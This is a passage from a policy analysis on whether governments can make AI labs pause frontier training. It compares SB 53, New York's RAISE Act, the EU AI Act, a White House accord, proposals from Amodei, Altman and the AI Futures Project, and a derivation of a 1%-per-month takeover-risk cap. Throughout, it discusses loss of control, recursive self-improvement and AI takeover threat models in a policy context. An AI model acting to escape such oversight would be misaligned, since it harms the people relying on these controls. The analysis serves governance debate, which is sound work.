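The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a training run or block a release. It could still give some legal force to a company's promise to pause, because a company that puts one in its framework and then ignores it has broken the law.

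A company can easily avoid this by changing its framework, which it may do at any time as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. It can also leave the promise out of the framework. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a commitment in the policy need not appear in the legal document.

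The compute threshold leaves another gap. A company that has trained even one model above it remains subject to SB 53, but has to publish a report only when it releases a model above the threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours.

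The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this group. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has little power over a model that an American lab is still training or keeps for its own staff.

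The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models partly fills this gap. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They promise to decide in advance what level of systemic risk is acceptable, and to keep developing, selling or using a model only while its risks stay within that level. This comes closer to a pause rule than anything in the two American laws. But each company writes its own criteria, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

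| Rule | Can it require a pause? | Must the company publish or report its own rules? | Penalty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Yes, and it must follow them | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | It can take a model off the EU market, but can't generally halt training | It must document its models and their risks | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
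| EU code of practice | Only under criteria the company sets | It reports them to the Commission and publishes a summary if necessary | Through the AI Act |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, a $1 million penalty is about ten minutes' revenue, while a penalty of 3% of annual revenue is about 11 days' worth.

### Accords, subpoenas and lawsuits

In late September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board makes sure problems get fixed. The accord doesn't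 name a common auditor or test method and contains no trigger for a pause.

The government has already used an unrelated law to hold back models. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing undefined national security concerns, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu called it embarrassing that the department had to use an export law to delay the models' public release. The episode shows that officials can act quickly when they have a legal power they can use, but also that they can do so without publishing a standard or explaining their reasons.

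The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC might be able to use this power against a company that told customers it would pause and then didn't. But a company that never promised to pause wouldn't face this risk, so the power could also discourage firm commitments.

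California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A win for the state would make carelessness more expensive for every lab. Lawsuits are slow, though, and this one began four months after the attack. They can encourage a lab to pause before a disaster but are a poor way to stop a dangerous training run that is under way.

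### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's ideas for legislation became much stricter during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would check the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

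Such a power, like a voluntary release hold, would leave the self-improvement loop running. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that waiting until the public release of an AI capable of taking over would probably be too late. Delaying release could also make things worse, because society would have less chance to see and react to what the labs had built.

In November, Amodei proposed a law with five parts, which extends to training and internal use:

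1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models and try to break the company's security. The government can block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company hosts embedded evaluators, who check that its safety measures work as it claims.
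4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency can extend the wait substantially.
5. The government controls the general pace of development.

Prime's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) describes two methods Amodei considers for the fifth part. The government could limit the computing power that labs use for AI research, or it could block models that reach certain capabilities without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer, while a limit on computing power only slows them down.

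He is right about the incentive, but a capability limit is harder to enforce because regulators have to decide both what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. thezvi supports the first two parts, risk reports and tests, but similarly doubts that anyone can specify them in a way that a reluctant company couldn't game.

The waiting period is easier to check, because evaluators can look for the new model in the records of research jobs. But the law must carefully define "significantly more capable". Otherwise, a lab could avoid ever having to wait by training a series of models that each improve only a little on the last. The law should compare each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small gains add up.

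Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026), he thinks the plan would still let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. The agency's power to extend the wait is very important, because progress could still speed up if the wait were fixed.

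### A limit relative to people

On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limit would rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. They argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly.

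This differs from most pause criteria because a company with excellent safeguards could still have to stop. Altman and Brockman would combine it with safeguard-based thresholds like those Pachocki proposed.

The limit isn't ready to become law. Nobody has a scale that measures how far an AI exceeds people in general, and pretraining loss and Epoch AI's index don't compare models with people. Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit should be or who would enforce it. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the limit a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

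The company was more specific about enforcement three years earlier. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that could inspect AI systems and require audits, and a possible cap on yearly growth in frontier capabilities. A yearly cap would be much easier to write down. For example, a limit of eight points a year on Epoch AI's index would return progress to roughly its pace before April 2024. A cap would still depend on an index that companies can't game, and it would eventually allow dangerous models.

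### Four options from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project offers four rules, roughly in order of how hard they are to carry out, and suggests choosing the second or third.

The first is a temporary stop on training, intended to last while officials prepare something better. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, which would let them keep earning money but leave no computing power for training. Companies could still stockpile data, and their human researchers could find ways to run models more cheaply.

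The second rule sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that some safety research will also improve capabilities, by about as much as another 5% of computing power would. Safety would get 83% of the computing power not serving customers, far more than the 6% that Anthropic estimated for its own research in July.

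To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the company would publish its code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. It could still use that share for capabilities research, but it would pay for all of it while its competitors got the results for free. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it once the system worked. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on customers' data, because otherwise "outside customers" could do part of the training for them.

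Under the third rule, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This wait is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's, and it applies even to small improvements. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has a time horizon about a sixth as long as the newest model's. A 90-day-old model's would be a little over half as long.

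The nine-month rule slows a lab most when AI is contributing most to research. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept the rule, because it will make little difference if they are right. Under the rule, the public would also probably use each model before the lab used it for research, so outsiders would have time to discover its faults. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

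The fourth rule limits risk directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to keep the risk below a maximum, such as 1% a month. The group considers this the best system if officials and assessors run it well, because a company could move faster by becoming safer.

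### Where 1% a month comes from

The 1% figure concerns the period from when AI fully automates coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. As an example, the AI Futures Project supposes that this period lasts 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It estimates that a good risk cap could reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China.

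Suppose three companies each run the same risk r every month for 18 months. That makes 54 company-months, and people stay in control only if nothing goes wrong in any of them. For a total risk of 40%, the chance of getting through all 54 is 60%:

(1 − r)^54 = 0.6, so r = 1 − 0.6^(1/54) ≈ 0.94%

This rounds to 1%. Without the cap, a total risk of 75% would mean about 2.5% per company per month.

The calculation assumes that the companies are equally dangerous, that the risk is the same every month and that one company's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The group expects less risk early on and more later, so it would set the maximum above the average. The calculation also assumes that the period still lasts 18 months, although a cap that works would probably make it longer. If companies ran at exactly 1% under other conditions, the total would change considerably:

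| Conditions | Total risk of takeover |
|---|---|
| Three companies for 18 months | 42% |
| Three companies for 30 months | 60% |
| Five companies for 18 months | 60% |
| Three companies for 18 months, but the true risk is twice what assessors report | 66% |

A monthly cap on risk could allow more total risk if it slows companies down and keeps them in the dangerous period for longer. Lawmakers could avoid this by capping the total risk for the whole industry over the whole period, then dividing that total among the companies. Each new company would then reduce the existing companies' shares, which they would resist.

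More seriously, nobody can measure a 1% chance of an event that has never happened, and assessors could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two. The group itself calls a 1% monthly risk enormously high, since the FAA allows only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a plane crash is much less serious. The estimates would still be useful for comparing companies or judging whether a new safeguard had reduced the danger, but they are too uncertain to be the only basis for deciding whether a lab can start its next training run.

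### Which rules could a government enforce?

| Rule | Ease of checking | Room for gaming | Cost | Openness to political abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, with a power to block (Amodei) | Moderate; depends on the tests | High if companies can train for the tests | Low unless the agency blocks a model | High; officials judge each model |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days (Amodei) | Fairly easy for embedded evaluators | Moderate; labs may use nearly finished versions | Moderate | Low, except for extensions |
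| Limit relative to people (Altman and Brockman) | Very hard; no agreed scale | High | Unknown; could halt the strongest models | High; whoever sets the limit can move it |
| Temporary stop (AI Futures Project) | Easy | Low; labs can stockpile data | Very high | Low if it covers every lab |
| Minimum computing shares (AI Futures Project) | Fairly easy from computing records | Moderate; outside customers may help with training | High | Low |
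| Only models at least nine months old (AI Futures Project) | Moderate; auditors must recognise AI research | Moderate; exemptions invite relabelling | High where AI does much of the research | Low |
| Cap on assessed risk (AI Futures Project) | Very hard | High; companies will press assessors for low estimates | Low for a safe lab, high for a dangerous one | High; bias is hard to prove |

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares this problem with nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Similarly, nobody outside a data centre can tell how fast an AI is improving itself. Under a domestic law, a government can send evaluators inside to check.

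The rules that are easiest to check also give officials the least freedom to favour one company over another, so they are a sensible place to begin, even though they will sometimes slow down safe work. A government could require a waiting period and a small minimum share of resources for safety now, and keep the temporary stop ready for an emergency. It could then use risk assessments to decide whether a particular lab should wait longer. Using them to shorten a wait would be riskier, because companies would have a strong reason to press assessors for low estimates.

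### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Leaders who call for regulation may expect to benefit from it. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it to their advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. Expensive tests and legal work are a much smaller burden for Anthropic than for a new competitor.

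The main concern in Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* is that a new lab could run out of money while waiting for an assessor if only a few firms qualify and appointments take months. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by exempting small companies and setting deadlines for assessors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI's lobbyists have backed in part, would require continuous outside assessment only of companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. It would also require a government watchdog to check each year whether there are enough assessors.

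Capture can also leave a law too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that scientists can't yet reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so official approval could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but a weaker one to waiting periods and computing shares, which don't require anyone to certify that a model is safe.

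Anthropic's own lobbying gives critics some support. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had given to a few congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block the model and support its request with an independent evaluator's assessment. He added that the company had not yet put some ideas, such as pacing, into legal language because they were too new.

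Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, thought Amodei's November essay was very good but didn't expect Anthropic to act on it. The October draft was the only federal bill he knew of that the company had supported. He suggested a test in which somebody writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports the bill.

### Who checks the regulator?

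Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The concern is reasonable, though the complaint is unfair to Amodei's June essay, which asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The AI Futures Project warns that officials could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company they disliked, and that nobody could easily prove the bias. Requiring every company to devote 70% of its computing power to customers gives officials much less opportunity to do this.

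Court approval, as in Anthropic's draft, would restrain officials but might take too long in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency restrictions first and a limited review by the courts afterwards. A law could combine the two:

The agency may stop a company's training or use of a model for up to 30 days if an independent evaluator finds in writing that a listed trigger applies. The agency publishes its reasons, omitting only security-sensitive details. To continue the stop, it must persuade a federal court within those 30 days. The stop then lasts until the evaluator confirms that the company has met the restart conditions. The same triggers and conditions apply to every company.

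This clause would have barred the Commerce Department from relying on undefined security concerns, as it did in June. An official who wanted to harm a company could still interrupt its work for a month, so the law should also limit repeat orders based on the same facts.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, objects that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long waits for approval. But the number of models is small. If five labs each finish a frontier model every two months, an agency would have 30 to review each year. If each review took 30 days, two or three would be under way at a time. If each took 11 weeks, as METR's investigation at Anthropic did, there would be about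 six. A well-funded agency could manage that, although qualified evaluators are scarce.

Sacks also fears that the US would lose ground to China, which wouldn't accept the same limits. A regulator could relax the limits if Chinese labs began to catch up, but the law would have to state how close they must get before that happens. Otherwise, companies would cite China to oppose every delay.

### Can states go further?

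Pre-emption means that a federal law prevents states from making their own rules on the same subject. Its supporters argue that companies shouldn't have to satisfy 50 sets of rules. In 2025 the Senate considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which a committee rewrote as a condition for federal broadband money. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes opponents as different as Marjorie Taylor Greene and Elizabeth Warren. A group of 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, also urged Congress to drop the moratorium. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

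A narrower version returned in June 2026 in a House draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) explains that states would keep their power over how people use AI but would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies develop it. Training and internal use are both development, so no state could have ordered a lab to stop either one under such a law.

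Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed every safety rule. He also wants federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's October draft, by contrast, would have overridden some state laws. In thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino defends narrow pre-emption of state law in exchange for stronger national rules and promises to make the states' role clearer. thezvi replies that the draft was nowhere near strong enough to justify the exchange.

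There is a good case for uniform reporting forms and testing methods, because they save companies work without making anyone less safe. The case for barring states from ordering a pause is much weaker while no federal agency can order one. If Congress gives an agency that power, it could reasonably ask states to use the same tests but let them set stricter limits.

### Bills before Congress

By September 2026, members of both parties had proposed several bills, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) summarises:

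| Bill | What it would do | Could it require a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | License independent assessors and require audits | Yes, if a company's actions create an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat; Moran, Republican) | Make companies keep a way to suspend or shut down advanced systems and plan how to respond to incidents | It would make a stop possible; responses range from an initial slowdown to a full stop |
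| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, independent; Casar, Democrat) | Permanently ban superintelligence | Yes; advanced development would pause until Congress passed comprehensive rules |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Democrat; Lawler, Republican) | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents | No |

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a pause rule that a lab could plan for, and it carries civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Its weakness is that it requires the danger to be "imminent". A lab could be one or two models away from a serious danger, with no working safeguards, and still argue that no catastrophe was imminent. Crossing an early-warning threshold would therefore have little effect unless the drafters made it a separate ground for a stop.

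Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs House Democrats' work on AI, also wants the government itself to review the most advanced models, because he thinks private audits aren't enough. Government review would avoid relying on assessors who may want to keep large companies as clients. But the government would have to hire many more specialists and compete with the labs for them.

None of these bills was likely to pass before the November elections. The House was about to leave for the campaign, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. Democrats then won both chambers, and they take control in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill and could pass one over the next few years, though the White House may not welcome it. Some senators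 are discussing a dedicated AI committee, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

Bills that haven't passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most will need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who opposes broad restrictions, can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He has signed a voluntary accord on audits, so a bill requiring those audits has a better chance of becoming law than one letting an agency order labs to stop training.

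States may act sooner. Democrats also gained governorships in November, and a state such as California could amend its existing law to include a power to pause. If one did, a federal bill that provided only for audits but took away the states' power over development would leave officials less able to stop a dangerous training run than if Congress had passed nothing.
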